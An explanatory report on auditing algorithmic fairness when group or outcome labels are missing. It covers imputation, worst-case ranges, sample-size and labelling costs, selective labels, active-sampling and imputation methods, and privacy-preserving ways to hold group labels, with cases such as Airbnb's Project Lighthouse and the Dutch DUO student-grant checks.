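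Filling in each missing group label only once makes the result look more certain than it is. Multiple imputation fills in the labels several times with different plausible values, and the spread of the results shows how much they depend on the guesses. The spread doesn't show whether the model behind the guesses is wrong. Zhang, Rose and colleagues (2022), in *Multiple Imputation of Missing Race and Ethnicity*, dealt with COVID-19 records that lacked race in 35.8% of cases and ethnicity in 47.2%.

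Imputation can also change one measure of a gap but not another. *Modeling the Potential Impact of Missing Race and Ethnicity Data* tested five ways of distributing records of sexually transmitted infections that lacked race among groups. Nationally, the absolute differences between groups grew notably while the ratios barely changed. This can happen when imputation raises each group's rate by the same proportion. If two groups have 30 and 10 known cases per 100,000 people and both rates rise by a quarter, the difference grows from 20 to 25 but the ratio is still three to one.

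### Worst-case ranges

The third remedy requires no assumption about why people left the question blank. The lender approved 112 of the 280 unlabelled applicants and rejected 168. The auditor assigns these applicants to groups in the way most favourable to group a, then in the way most favourable to group b.

If all 112 approved applicants who didn't state a group belonged to group a and all 168 rejected ones to group b, the approval rates would be 77.3% for a and 44.4% for b. If the reverse were true, they would be 39.2% and 67.6%. The gap could therefore be anywhere from 33 points in favour of a to 28 points in favour of b. If an auditor also knew that a had 400 members and b had 600, the range would narrow to between 20 points in favour of a and 27 in favour of b, so either group could still have the higher approval rate.

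A sensitivity analysis is a compromise between this range and a single estimate. It measures how badly an assumption would have to fail to change the conclusion. Suppose the auditor accepts that approved applicants from both groups answered at the same rate. The gap in favour of a then disappears if rejected members of a answered at three quarters of the rate of rejected members of b, and at any lower ratio b is ahead. The true ratio is one half. A reader can judge whether such a difference is plausible, and a small follow-up survey of rejected applicants who left the question blank could test it.

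### Tomar's benchmark

Audits often compare several ways of correcting a model and recommend one. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, tested how much missing labels change that recommendation, using data from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey. The four tasks were to predict people's income, employment and public health insurance coverage, and whether they had moved house. Each task had 28 ways of dividing the data into training and test sets, and Tomar ran each division five times with different seeds (the numbers that start a program's random choices), giving 4 × 28 × 5 = 560 clusters.

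In each cluster, the audit recommended either an uncorrected model or one of four corrections, including the separate thresholds for each group that Hardt and colleagues proposed. It made this choice under four criteria, such as the smallest gap in approval rates. Tomar then hid race and sex labels in ten ways and checked whether the recommendation changed. Seven of these hid labels at random. In the other three, people in the largest combination of race and sex kept their labels at four times the rate of everyone else.

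| Share of labels kept | Recommendation changed, labels hidden by chance | Recommendation changed, labels hidden unevenly |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20.1% | |
| 50% | 29.5% | 36.5% |
| 20% | 38.2% | 43.2% |
| 10% | 42.2% | 44.6% |
| None | 60.2% | |

With labels missing, the recommendation changed in 37.3% of the 22,400 comparisons. It changed more often, 53.8% of the time, when every label was present and only the seed changed. Many of the methods were nearly tied, so small differences decided which one the audit recommended. Among cases where each audit's choice led by at least a percentage point, missing labels changed the recommendation 18.1% of the time.

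The 60.2% figure with no labels is above the rerun figure, but Tomar shows that it is mostly an artefact. Without labels, two of the corrections produce the same predictions as the uncorrected model. The audit broke such ties alphabetically, so it often "changed" its recommendation from one name to another for the same model. Counting identical models once lowers the figure to 43.7%.

Tomar warns that the main comparison is uneven, because hiding labels left the sampled people the same within each run, whereas a new seed also changed which people the audit sampled. The 53.8% therefore measures the instability of a whole rerun. A rerun on the same people would probably give a lower figure, which some of the missing-label scenarios might then exceed. The result also depends on the set of methods. With only three methods to choose from, hiding labels unevenly until 10% were left changed the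 recommendation 41.4% of the time, slightly above the 39.8% for a rerun.

A second limit, which matters more for real audits, is that Tomar hid labels only from the programs that trained and corrected the models, and always used everybody's labels to measure the gaps and pick a method. In the lender's example, the error arises when measuring the gaps, a step for which the benchmark had complete labels. The benchmark shows that missing labels may do little harm when building a fairer model, as long as someone can evaluate the model with complete labels. This evidence is too narrow to support Tomar's broader conclusion that missing labels matter less than publishing rates without a baseline.

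### What an audit should disclose

Tomar proposes an Audit Disclosure Standard with nine items, three for each of three questions:

| Question | What the audit should state |
|---|---|
| What did it compare? | Every method it could have recommended; the rule for choosing, including tolerances and tie-breakers; which methods gave identical predictions |
| What is the comparison worth? | How often the result changes on a rerun with all labels present; the share of labels available and the number of unknown records; whether labels went missing by chance or more often in some groups |
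| Who bears the cost? | Gaps for combinations such as race and sex together; accuracy for the worst-served group; which group that is and how often it changes |

The items on cost are based on a result from the same benchmark. Separate thresholds reduced the largest gap in error rates between combinations of race and sex by 8.7 points on average, but lowered accuracy by 13.3 points for both the whole population and the worst-served group. An audit that published only the gaps would have shown an improvement and left out the loss of accuracy.

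New York City law already requires some of this, since a published audit must state how many people's group is unknown. Tomar argues that the rest adds little burden because no item needs demographic data that the institution doesn't already hold. That is doubtful for two items. An organisation that lacks labels can't rerun the audit "with all labels present", though it could rerun it on the people who answered. Nor can it be sure why labels are missing. Tomar knew because Tomar had hidden them, while a lender with 280 blanks can only guess. The lender can still publish its response rates separately for approved and rejected applicants, along with the worst-case range. Neither is on Tomar's list, and both need only data that the lender already has.

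## What does it cost to label an audit sample, and how few labels are enough?

An organisation that lacks labels can collect them for a sample. It can ask the people sampled to state their group, and pay clinicians, clerks or other annotators to work out which decisions were right. The cost depends on how many people the sample must include and how long each label takes.

### Sample sizes

A gap measured in a sample will differ somewhat from the gap in the whole population. If an auditor samples $n_a$ people from one group and $n_b$ from another, and the groups' true rates are $p_a$ and $p_b$, then 95% of the time the measured gap will lie within this distance of the true one:

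$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_a(1-p_a)}{n_a}+\frac{p_b(1-p_b)}{n_b}}$$

This distance, the margin of error, is widest when both rates are near 50%. The auditor then needs about 768 people from each group for a margin of 5 points. If both rates are near 90%, 277 from each group is enough. Halving the margin takes four times as many people.

To measure an approval gap, the auditor needs only group labels for the people in the audit sample, because the decisions about them are already on record. Measuring a true-positive gap costs much more, because only people who merited a favourable decision count towards it. Suppose a hospital uses a model to pick patients for extra care, 10% of patients in each of two groups need this care, and the smaller group makes up 5% of all patients. To find 768 members of the smaller group who need the care, clinicians have to review the records of 7,680 members. Without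 group labels, they have to review 153,600 patients drawn at random. With group labels, they could review 7,680 patients from each group, or 15,360 in all.

This comparison exaggerates the difference. A random sample of 153,600 patients would also contain about 14,600 members of the larger group who need care, enough to estimate that group's rate almost exactly and bring the margin down to 3.6 points. About 81,000 patients are enough for a margin of 5 points.

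| How the hospital draws the sample | Outcome labels | Hours, at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| At random, until the smaller group yields 768 patients who need care | 153,600 | 12,800 |
| At random, until the margin on the gap is 5 points | about 81,000 | about 6,700 |
| In equal numbers from each group, using group labels | 15,360 | 1,280 |

Missing group labels therefore multiply the cost of the outcome labels by at least five in this example.

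A hospital that has neither label should collect the group labels first. It would have to ask about 153,600 patients to find 7,680 members of the smaller group, but a question on a form takes seconds of staff time, while a record review takes minutes. An organisation can also pay people to judge how others look, as Airbnb has done with perceived race. The hospital could ask fewer people by using neighbourhood as a proxy. If it sampled only neighbourhoods where 40% of patients belong to the group, it would have to ask 19,200 people. But members who live there may fare differently from members elsewhere, as they did in the mortgage data, so the hospital would also have to sample other neighbourhoods and weight the results.

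### Detecting a gap

A margin of 5 points is not enough to detect a gap of 5 points reliably. If the true gap is exactly 5 points, half of all samples will show a smaller one, and the range around it will include zero. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for the total sample that an auditor needs:

$$n=\left(\frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2}+z_{1-\beta})\,(\sigma_a+\sigma_b)}{\tau-U}\right)^2$$

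Here τ is the gap the auditor expects, U is the largest gap the auditor would tolerate, and σ measures how much the result varies from person to person in each group. For an approval rate p, σ² is p(1 − p). For a true-positive rate, σ² is the same expression divided by the share of the group who merited a favourable decision, which is why rare outcomes require such large samples. The two z terms add up to 2.8 if the auditor accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real gap.

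For a 5-point gap with rates near 50% and no tolerance, the formula gives about 1,570 people per group, twice the earlier figure. If the auditor tolerates a gap of up to 2 points, the required sample almost triples.

The formula assumes that the auditor splits the sample between the groups in proportion to σ. Singh and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts from US census survey data whether someone earns more than $50,000. Black people made up 7% of the data. The model predicted high earnings for 35% of Black people and 44% of white people. With this split, an auditor needs 855 people to detect the gap. A random sample would need about 3,400, because so few of them would be Black. The gap in true-positive rates was 11 points, and detecting it takes 1,379 people. The share of negative predictions that were correct differed between the groups by only 0.3 points, and detecting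 that gap would take 846,671 people.

Some groups are too small for any test. Suppose a lender refuses half of all applicants and a group has four members. Even if the lender refuses all four, this would happen by chance one time in sixteen, which is too often to meet the usual 5% standard. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) gives the smallest share of refusals that would count as evidence for each group size and overall refusal rate.

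A finding of "no significant gap" may reflect a small sample. In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) tested an auditing program on artificial data for 16 diseases and 15 patient characteristics, such as insurance and housing. The number of diseases in which a characteristic showed a significant gap was only moderately related to the size of the gap (a rank correlation of 0.56, where 1 is a perfect match), and more closely related to the size of the gap divided by the smallest gap the sample could detect (0.78). Auditors who report no significant gap should also report the smallest gap their sample could detect.

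Several auditors with small samples could also pool them. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) proposes this for audits of language models, where each auditor has its own set of test questions. But a participant who colludes with the model's provider can submit made-up numbers to push the joint verdict towards "fair".

### Time and pay

Labelling one item takes anywhere from under a second to half an hour. Gao and Gronsbell report that crowdworkers can label two everyday photographs a second, while a medical image takes 2 to 15 minutes and a hospital discharge summary takes up to 10 minutes.

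Short, structured documents are quicker to label. In *How green are large language models for radiology report labelling?*, eight radiologists recorded 14 items for each of 2,923 scan reports, which followed a fixed template, and took a median of 40 seconds per report. By contrast, reviewers in *A Semiautomated Chart Review for Assessing the Development of Radiation Pneumonitis* spent an average of 30 minutes per patient, with an average of 28 documents in each chart. *Development and Validation of a Large Language Model Case Identification Strategy*, on a disease of the oesophagus, gives 15 to 20 minutes per patient. At 30 minutes each, the hospital's 15,360 patients would take 7,680 hours, nearly four years of full-time work for one reviewer.

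These times usually cover one reading by one person, and good labels need more than that. *Comparing deep learning and concept extraction based methods for patient phenotyping* labeled 1,610 discharge summaries for ten conditions, with at least two readings for each label. When readers disagree, someone has to settle it. In *Using Large Language Models to Annotate Complex Cases of Social Determinants*, annotators needed 1.38 minutes per clinical note, many of them one to five sentences long, but settling a disagreement took anywhere from less than a minute to more than 20.

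Pay varies even more than time. By its own count, the job board AITraining.jobs puts the median advertised rate for people who label data and train AI models at $50 an hour (*AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, 2026). *The AI Training Rate Card*, from the same company, lists rates from $24 to $300 an hour for work in law, medicine and finance, depending on the platform. At $50 an hour, the hospital would pay $64,000 for 1,280 hours or $640,000 for 12,800. At $300 an hour, 1,280 hours would cost $384,000.

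Advertised rates can also overstate what annotators earn. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on US data workers by the union AWU-CWA and the campaign group TechEquity, describes low wages, unpaid training and time spent waiting for work. Auditors have a practical reason to pay for that time, because hurried annotators make mistakes that look like the model's errors.

### Outcomes that exist only for people who were accepted

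Some outcome labels cannot be obtained at any price. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes outcomes that exist but are hidden, such as a disease in a patient whom nobody tested, from outcomes that never occur, such as repayment of a loan that the bank refused. A clinician can sometimes recover a hidden outcome from the records, but no annotator can determine whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

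Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and their standard example is bail. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that judges use risk scores to predict what defendants will do if released, but no one can observe what a detained defendant would have done. The data therefore cover only the people earlier judges thought safe enough to release.

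Missing outcomes don't affect the approval gap, which depends only on lending decisions, but they can hide the true-positive gap. If a bank knows outcomes only for borrowers it approved, every known repayer is someone it approved. Its measured true-positive rate is then 100% in every group, so the measured gap is always zero.

The same problem arises, less obviously, when a bank tests a new model on past borrowers. Among the thousand loan applicants, 450 in group A and 200 in group B would repay, and the bank approved 360 and 140 of them, respectively. Suppose a new model approves 90% of those past borrowers in each group, so it looks equal. Suppose it would also approve half of the 90 repayers in A whom the old system refused, but only a fifth of the 60 in B. Its true-positive rate is then 369 of 450 (82%) in A and 138 of 200 (69%) in B, a gap of 13 points that the bank can't detect from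 its records.

The error can be large in real data too. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* cites research showing that tests on approved applicants systematically misrepresent the accuracy and fairness of credit models for all applicants. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) adds that testing only on cases with known outcomes may overstate accuracy where it matters most, for example if detained defendants would not have reoffended.

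The cleanest remedy is to accept some people at random. The tax-audit study could simulate other ways of choosing returns because the IRS had examined a random set of them. Random acceptance is expensive for a lender. Of the 430 people the bank refused, 280 would default, so if it lent to 100 of them at random, about 65 would fail to repay. On average, each outcome label would cost the bank part of a loan, and borrowers who defaulted would end up with damaged credit records.

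A cheaper remedy is to train a second model on approved applicants and use it to predict outcomes for refused ones, as *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* does. The auditor then has to assume that refused applicants would have repaid as often as approved applicants with the same recorded details. That is doubtful if loan officers refused people for reasons that aren't in the file. An auditor who won't assume this can report the range of gaps that fit the data, which is very wide for the thousand applicants.

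### Which labels each method saves

Auditors who can buy outcome labels have ways to learn more from each one. The main methods differ in what they save, and most require group labels, which many auditors don't have.

| Method | What it saves | Group labels | Outcome labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stratified sampling by group | Outcome labels | Known for everyone | Bought for the sample |
| Adaptive sampling (PartiBandits) | Whichever label is missing | Can be the label that the auditor buys | Can be the label that the auditor buys |
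| Imputing outcomes (Infairness) | Outcome labels | Known for everyone | Bought for a random sample |
| Sequential tests | Queries to the model | Known for each person tested | Known, for a true-positive gap |
| Active querying (BAFA) | Queries to the model | Known for the whole pool | Known for the whole pool |

Stratified sampling is what the hospital did when it drew equal numbers from each group. The others need more explanation.

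### Adaptive sampling

An auditor can stratify by anything that predicts the missing label. Suppose half of a population lives in areas where 95% of people belong to group a, and the other half in areas where 5% do. The variance of group membership is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 across the whole population, but only 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 within each half. An auditor who samples each half separately and combines the results needs about a fifth as many labels as a simple random sample would need to estimate a's share of the population with the same precision.

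Real auditors rarely know the best strata in advance. Morimoto, Goldin and Ho (2025), in *Near-Exponential Savings for Mean Estimation with Active Learning*, propose a program called PartiBandits that finds them while it collects labels. (Goldin and Ho also worked on the tax-audit study.) The program works in two stages:

1. It spends half of the label budget on learning a rule that predicts the label, requesting labels for the people about whom the candidate rules disagree. The rule's predictions become the strata, so that people in the same stratum mostly have the same label.
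2. It spends the other half on measuring the strata. It labels a few people in each, then repeatedly picks the next person from the stratum where another label would reduce the uncertainty most. At the end it averages the strata in proportion to their size.

If the rule predicts labels well, the labels within each stratum are nearly all the same, so few are needed. If it predicts them badly, the theory still guarantees that the error shrinks about as fast as a random sample's, up to a constant factor.

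That constant matters for small audits. In a simulation on the health records of more than six million US patients, Morimoto and colleagues estimated the share who were Black and had high blood pressure, using ZIP codes to predict race. Plain random sampling was more accurate than PartiBandits at small budgets, probably because half of a small budget isn't enough to learn useful strata. PartiBandits overtook it as the budget grew.

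The test was also partly favourable, because it included only patients whose ZIP codes put them in the highest or lowest 5% by probability of being Black, where the proxy is most informative. The researchers argue correctly that saving labels on these patients frees up labels for the rest, but the simulation doesn't show how many labels an audit would save over a whole population.

PartiBandits estimates an average, so an auditor has to calculate a gap between groups from several averages. The approval rate of group a is the share of people who are both members of a and approved, divided by the share who are members. The first share takes fewer labels to estimate, because refused people can't count toward it and the program doesn't need their group labels. Morimoto and colleagues use the same shortcut for patients without high blood pressure. The second share requires labels from refused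 people as well.

### Imputing outcomes from a small labelled set

A hospital may have reviewed 400 patients and have model scores for 20,000 more. The usual audit throws the 20,000 away. Gao and Gronsbell's method, Infairness, uses them in three steps. Within each group, it fits a regression on the reviewed patients that predicts the outcome from the model's score, its decision and other recorded facts such as age or insurance. It then uses this regression to give every unreviewed patient a probability $\hat m$ of having the disease. Finally, it computes the group's true-positive rate from the probabilities:

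$$\widehat{\mathrm{TPR}}=\frac{\sum D_i\,\hat m_i}{\sum \hat m_i}$$

Unreviewed records can improve an estimate by correcting for chance imbalances in the reviewed sample. Suppose clinicians review 200 members of a group. The model flagged 40 of them, of whom 24 have the disease, and did not flag the other 160, of whom 8 have it. The true-positive rate in the sample is 24 of 32, or 75%. But the hospital has 10,000 unreviewed members of the group, and the model flagged 18% of them, compared with 20% of the sample. If 60% of the flagged patients and 5% of the others are ill, as in the sample, then 1,080 flagged patients and 410 others are ill, which gives a true-positive rate of 72.5%. The sample's rate was higher because it happened to contain too many flagged patients. Scores and other information about the patients can correct for more imbalances of this kind.

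The regression may well be wrong about individual patients, but Infairness can still estimate the true-positive rate because that rate depends only on the average prediction among flagged patients and the average among unflagged ones. Infairness includes the model's decision among the predictors, so the fitting procedure makes both averages correct.

Gao and Gronsbell tried Infairness on a model that detects depression from discharge summaries. They had outcome labels for 872 patients and none for 28,766. Compared with an audit of the 872 alone, Infairness cut the variance of the true-positive and false-positive gaps between white and non-white patients by at least 43.5%, so the hospital would need 43.5% fewer labels for the same precision. The margin of error shrank by about a quarter, but the range for both gaps still included zero.

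### The risk of a confident mistake

The main alternative is an older method from Ji, Smyth and Steyvers (2020), *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?*, which also combines a few labels with many unlabelled cases. This Bayesian method assumes a particular mathematical form for the relation between scores and outcomes, adjusts the scores to fit, and shares information across groups. In their tests, it consistently reduced errors on several well-known fairness datasets.

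When the assumption holds, it is the better method, and it was the most precise of all those compared in Gao and Gronsbell's simulation of that case. But in a second simulation, where the scores also depended on another fact about the patient, it substantially understated the true-positive gap. Its 95% ranges contained the true gap only about 70% of the time with 400 labels and less than 40% of the time with 1,000, because the extra labels narrowed the ranges around the wrong value. Infairness's ranges contained the true gap close to 95% of the time in both simulations. An auditor usually can't tell in advance which case applies, so Infairness, the more cautious method, seems the better default.

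Infairness requires knowing the group of every patient, reviewed or not. The reviewed patients must also be a random sample, either of everyone or within each group, so Infairness can't correct for the selection in a lender's records, where only approved people are labelled. With very small samples (100 labels, about 40 of them in the smaller group), its ranges were too narrow, though no more so than those of the other methods.

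### Stopping early

A fixed sample size wastes labels when the gap is large. If a model approves 80% of one group and 20% of the other, an auditor will see the gap long before labeling the 768th person. But repeatedly checking an ordinary significance test and stopping at the first significant result raises the false positive rate. When there is no gap, an auditor who checks a 5% test this way at five evenly spaced points will report one about 14% of the time.

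Sequential tests let an auditor check the results repeatedly as they come in. In Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, the auditor tolerates a gap of up to 5 points and tests one person at a time. After each result, a program finds the best-fitting unacceptable gap and the best-fitting acceptable gap, and compares how probable the data so far are under each. If the data are at least 16 times more probable under the unacceptable gap, the audit stops and the model fails. If they are at least 4.75 times more probable under the acceptable gap, the audit stops and the model passes. Otherwise the audit continues until it has tested 4,000 people or there is no one left to test.

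The test used two census datasets and models that predict high earnings, with sex as the protected attribute. Depending on the setup, the auditor could see only the yes-or-no decision, the score behind it, or the logit, which is the raw number the model converts into a score. The table gives the average number of queries over 20 runs for one of the models.

| Dataset and measure | True gap | Decisions only | Scores | Logits |
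|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Community Survey, approval gap | 9.2 points | 2,349 | 2,157 | 708 |
| Adult, approval gap | 17.2 points | 191 | 94 | 77 |
| American Community Survey, true-positive gap | 2.0 points | 2,711 | 1,060 | 3,329 (mostly inconclusive) |
| Adult, true-positive gap | 7.5 points | 2,751 (mostly inconclusive) | 2,757 (mostly inconclusive) | 2,512 (mostly inconclusive) |

Early stopping saves the most queries when the gap is far from the tolerance. The auditor needed fewer than 200 queries, a twentieth of the budget, to reach a verdict on the 17-point gap. For the 7.5-point gap, which was just above the tolerance, the auditor reached no verdict in 80% of the runs that used only decisions.

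Access to logits helped in auditing approval gaps but not true-positive gaps. Part of the reason may be that an audit of scores or logits measures the difference between the groups' average scores, and a model can have equal average scores but unequal decisions. Regulators who want vendors to open up their systems can cite the approval-gap result as support, but a finding about logits may not hold for the decisions.

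Pitsiorlas and colleagues compared the sequential test with a fixed test that always uses the whole budget. On the 9-point gap, the sequential test reached the right verdict in 75% of runs and no verdict in the rest, while the fixed test was right every time. On the Adult true-positive gap, the sequential test was right in 20% of runs and the fixed test in 100%. The Adult comparison is too harsh on the sequential test because the researchers defined the right answer as the gap in the full pool of test data. The fixed test used that full pool for the true-positive gap, so it could not have been wrong.

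The stopping limits also have no exact guarantee about error rates, as the researchers acknowledge. In one of the eight settings they checked, the test failed a compliant model in 10% of runs.

The savings in the table are in queries to the model and exclude labelling. To measure a true-positive gap, the researchers started from a pool of people they already knew to be high earners. If one person in ten merits a favourable decision, an auditor without such a pool would need about 27,000 outcome labels to find enough people for 2,711 queries.

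### Choosing which questions to ask a model

Auditors of language models often pay for each query or face limits on how many they can send. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, reduce the number of queries by choosing which ones to send. Their program, BAFA, scores from 0 to 1 how well a model ranks true cases above others, such as toxic comments above harmless ones, and measures how much the score differs between groups.

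BAFA starts by querying the model on a few texts from each group. It then trains two small language models to reproduce the answers so far, one with the largest gap between groups consistent with those answers and the other with the smallest. These two extremes give bounds on the gap. BAFA next queries the texts on which the two small models disagree most, because the answers will rule out one extreme or the other. It repeats the training and querying until the bounds are close enough.

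On a dataset of online comments, BAFA needed an average of 144 queries to estimate the gap to within 0.02, while random sampling stratified by group needed 5,956. The researchers had built a severe bias into that model, with a gap of about 0.14. On a second task, where GPT-4.1-mini guessed people's occupations from short biographies, BAFA needed 340 queries instead of 1,748. The gap on this task was only 0.02 to 0.045, so an estimate with an error of 0.02 could barely distinguish it from zero. BAFA also did worse than random sampling for the first 100 to 120 queries, and its bounds contained the true gap less often than on the comments.

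These savings don't reduce the cost of labels. Hartmann and colleagues assume that the auditor has outcome and group labels for the whole pool, about 50,000 texts in each case. Public datasets supply these labels for research, but an auditor without them would pay far more to commission them than to run several thousand queries. BAFA also retrains its small models every round, and its developers admit that the computing costs conflict with their aim of helping auditors who have little money.

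Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, need no outcome labels because they measure only the approval gap. Their program learns how the model treats members of different groups relative to each other without building a copy of the model, so the company's model stays confidential. One version still works if the company falsifies its answers less than half the time. But the auditor has to send a group label with each test case, so the method is for auditors who can choose or look up the group of every test case.

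### Language models as annotators

The other way to reduce labelling costs is to pay less for each label. In the study of the oesophageal disease, GPT-4 read a patient's record in 10 to 12 seconds for $0.50 to $0.80, while a clinician took 15 to 20 minutes. But setting up the program took 60 to 80 hours, enough time for a clinician to review 180 to 320 patients, so using a clinician is cheaper for a small audit.

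Label accuracy depends on how the labeling is done. In the study of radiology reports, radiologists were right on 95.0% of items and language models on 85.1% on average, but a hybrid workflow that used far less computing reached 98.5%. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proposes a statistical test for when a language model may replace human annotators.

Labels that pass a test of overall accuracy can still mislead a fairness audit, because errors that differ between groups can create a gap where none exists. Suppose that 10% of patients in each of two groups are ill, and that the audited model flags 80% of the ill and 20% of the healthy in both groups, so there is no gap in true-positive rates. A language model labels which patients are ill, and it recognises 90% of the ill patients in each group. But it wrongly labels 2% of healthy patients in group a as ill and 10%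 in group b, perhaps because clinicians write about the two groups differently.

| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Patients labelled ill | 10.8% | 18% |
| Labelled ill, and flagged by the audited model | 7.56% | 9% |
| Measured true-positive rate | 70% | 50% |
| Actual true-positive rate | 80% | 80% |

The audit would show a gap of 20 points. If group b made up 5% of patients, the language model would still be right about 97% of all patients, a higher accuracy than the radiologists achieved.

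The auditor can correct this with a modest number of human labels. In a method called prediction-powered inference, which Gao and Gronsbell count as a close relative of theirs, a program labels everyone and a clinician labels a random sample. The auditor then adds the average difference between the clinician's labels and the program's:

$$\hat\mu=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat m_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-\hat m_i)$$

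With a large enough sample from group b, the auditor would find that the program's 18% is 8 points too high and its 9% is 1 point too high. The corrected figures are 10% and 8%, which give a true-positive rate of 80% again. The auditor has to make the correction separately for each group, so this method needs group labels too.

How much work the clinician saves depends on how often the program and the clinician disagree. In group a, the program mislabels 2.8% of patients, and the clinician can estimate the share who are ill by reviewing about a third as many patients as would be needed without the program. In group b, the program mislabels 10% of patients, which is the same as the share who are ill, and the clinician saves no work.

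## Who can hold the group labels if the operator should not?

If an organisation stores group labels beside its decisions, a manager could use the labels to discriminate, and a thief could take both. But calculating an approval gap doesn't require anyone to see a person's group and decision together. For the thousand loan applicants, four totals are enough: 390 approved and 210 refused in group A, and 180 approved and 220 refused in group B. Several arrangements can produce such totals while keeping labels and decisions apart. They differ in who holds the labels and whom people have to trust.

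### An outside custodian

The simplest arrangement gives the labels to a third party. The bank assigns each applicant a random code and passes on a link to a custodian's survey. The custodian, perhaps a university, asks for the applicant's group and stores the answer under the code. Later the bank sends it the codes and decisions, and the custodian returns the four totals. The bank never learns anyone's group, and the custodian never learns anyone's name. This protection fails if the two compare files, and a custodian that depends on the bank for income may find it hard to refuse. (In the EU, Article 4a's bar on access by other parties may also stand in the way.)

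In 2020 Airbnb launched Project Lighthouse, which uses a similar design to measure whether guests of different races can book homes equally easily. Hosts who discriminate by race act on the race they perceive, so the project uses perceived race, judged from a guest's first name and profile photo. Fortune (2022) reported that Airbnb made these judgements itself. However, *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (Badrinarayanan, Jain and colleagues, 2024), a paper on LinkedIn's own system, describes an outside research partner making them.

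Airbnb encrypts the data it exchanges with the partner and applies two rules to the tables. Under k-anonymity, each combination of recorded details must belong to at least k people, so that no one can be singled out. Under p-sensitivity, the people who share a combination must include at least p different races. Without the second rule, all the guests with the same details could have the same race label, and an analyst would then know the race of each one.

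In a random sample of 750,000 booking requests from 2021, Black guests succeeded 91.4% of the time, Latino and Asian guests 93.4%, and white guests 94.1%. The gap of 2.7 points between Black and white guests means that Black guests failed to get a booking almost one and a half times as often. By late 2024 Airbnb had halved the gap, according to VRMA's *Airbnb's Quest to Tackle Racial Discrimination* (2024), and the success rate of Black guests had reached almost 95%. Airbnb (2025) credits this partly to its own changes, such as changing when hosts see a guest's photo. But success rates rose for every group, so something else may have helped too. All the figures come from the company. Airbnb's *2024 update* (2024) describes the tool as in use in the United States.

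### A statistics office that returns only totals

A national statistics office can be a better custodian of group labels than a private company, because it may already hold them and has no stake in the result. An example comes from the Netherlands, where the student finance agency DUO checked between 2012 and 2023 whether students who claimed the grant for living away from home really lived away. A simple set of rules gave each student a risk score based on type of education, age and distance from the parents' address. Staff then chose whom to investigate, and inspectors visited those students' homes.

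In 2023 journalists reported that the checks fell mostly on students with a migration background. DUO had no record of students' origins. The consultancy PwC examined migration figures for whole postcodes and could not say with certainty whether DUO had treated similar students alike. DUO then asked Statistics Netherlands, which has records of where residents and their parents were born. In May 2024 the office returned totals for 1,401 groups of students, such as those in each risk category or those whom staff had selected for a check. *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), a report by the Dutch non-profit Algorithm Audit, analysed these totals.

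Totals can still expose individuals. Someone who asked how many of 30 students were migrants, and then asked about 29 of the same students, could subtract one answer from the other and learn whether the thirtieth was a migrant. Statistics Netherlands therefore rounded every total to the nearest ten and withheld figures for groups of fewer than ten. Rounding hardly affects a total of 248,650 grant holders, but it can badly distort rates for small groups. A published figure of 20 out of 30 could stand for anything from 15 of 34 (44%) to 24 of 25 (96%).

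In 2014, 22% of grant holders had a non-European migration background, meaning that they or a parent were born outside Europe. The risk rules classed these students as high risk 2.0 times as often as students of Dutch origin. After staff made their choices, the ratio for home visits was 6.2. A test of the algorithm alone would have missed most of the disparity. Even among high-risk students, staff selected those with a non-European background 5.5 times as often. Algorithm Audit found no sign of prejudice by individual officials and pointed to work instructions as a possible cause, such as the rule exempting student houses from visits.

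Students with a non-European background were also 3.0 times as likely to receive a visit that found nothing wrong. The totals could not show whether these students misused the grant more often than others, because DUO had checked too few students at random to measure that. With only totals, auditors also cannot answer questions that nobody asked in advance. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) sorted the students into new groups in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, and had to estimate each group's share of migrants from the existing totals.

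Earlier work had relied on surnames, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought*, and the education minister told parliament that the figures made the bias look more pronounced. The government, which had already apologised, announced a compensation plan of €61 million. In November 2024 the Dutch data protection authority found that DUO had violated the GDPR, as DataGuidance's *Netherlands* (2024) reports. In June 2026 a state commission urged the government to stop this kind of profiling and check people at random, or check everyone. DUO is building a new system, and Erasmus Magazine's *Stop DUO-style fraud detection, advises state commission* reports that the minister has promised an independent review before DUO uses it.

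### Adding up numbers that nobody can read

A custodian still sees the labels, but secure multi-party computation lets two or more parties calculate a total from data that none of them can read. Suppose three approved applicants have the labels 1, 0 and 1, where 1 means the applicant belongs to group a. Each applicant's browser splits the label into two random-looking shares that add up to the label when only the last two digits of the sum are kept.

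| Applicant | Label | Share for party one | Share for party two |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 63 | 38 |
| Second | 0 | 17 | 83 |
| Third | 1 | 90 | 11 |
| Sum, last two digits | 2 | 70 | 32 |

Party one's share of 63 does not reveal the first applicant's group, because a label of 0 could have produced it just as easily. But the two sums, 70 and 32, add up to 102, and the last two digits correctly show that two of the three applicants belong to group a. The parties learn only this total unless they pool their shares. Real systems use much larger numbers.

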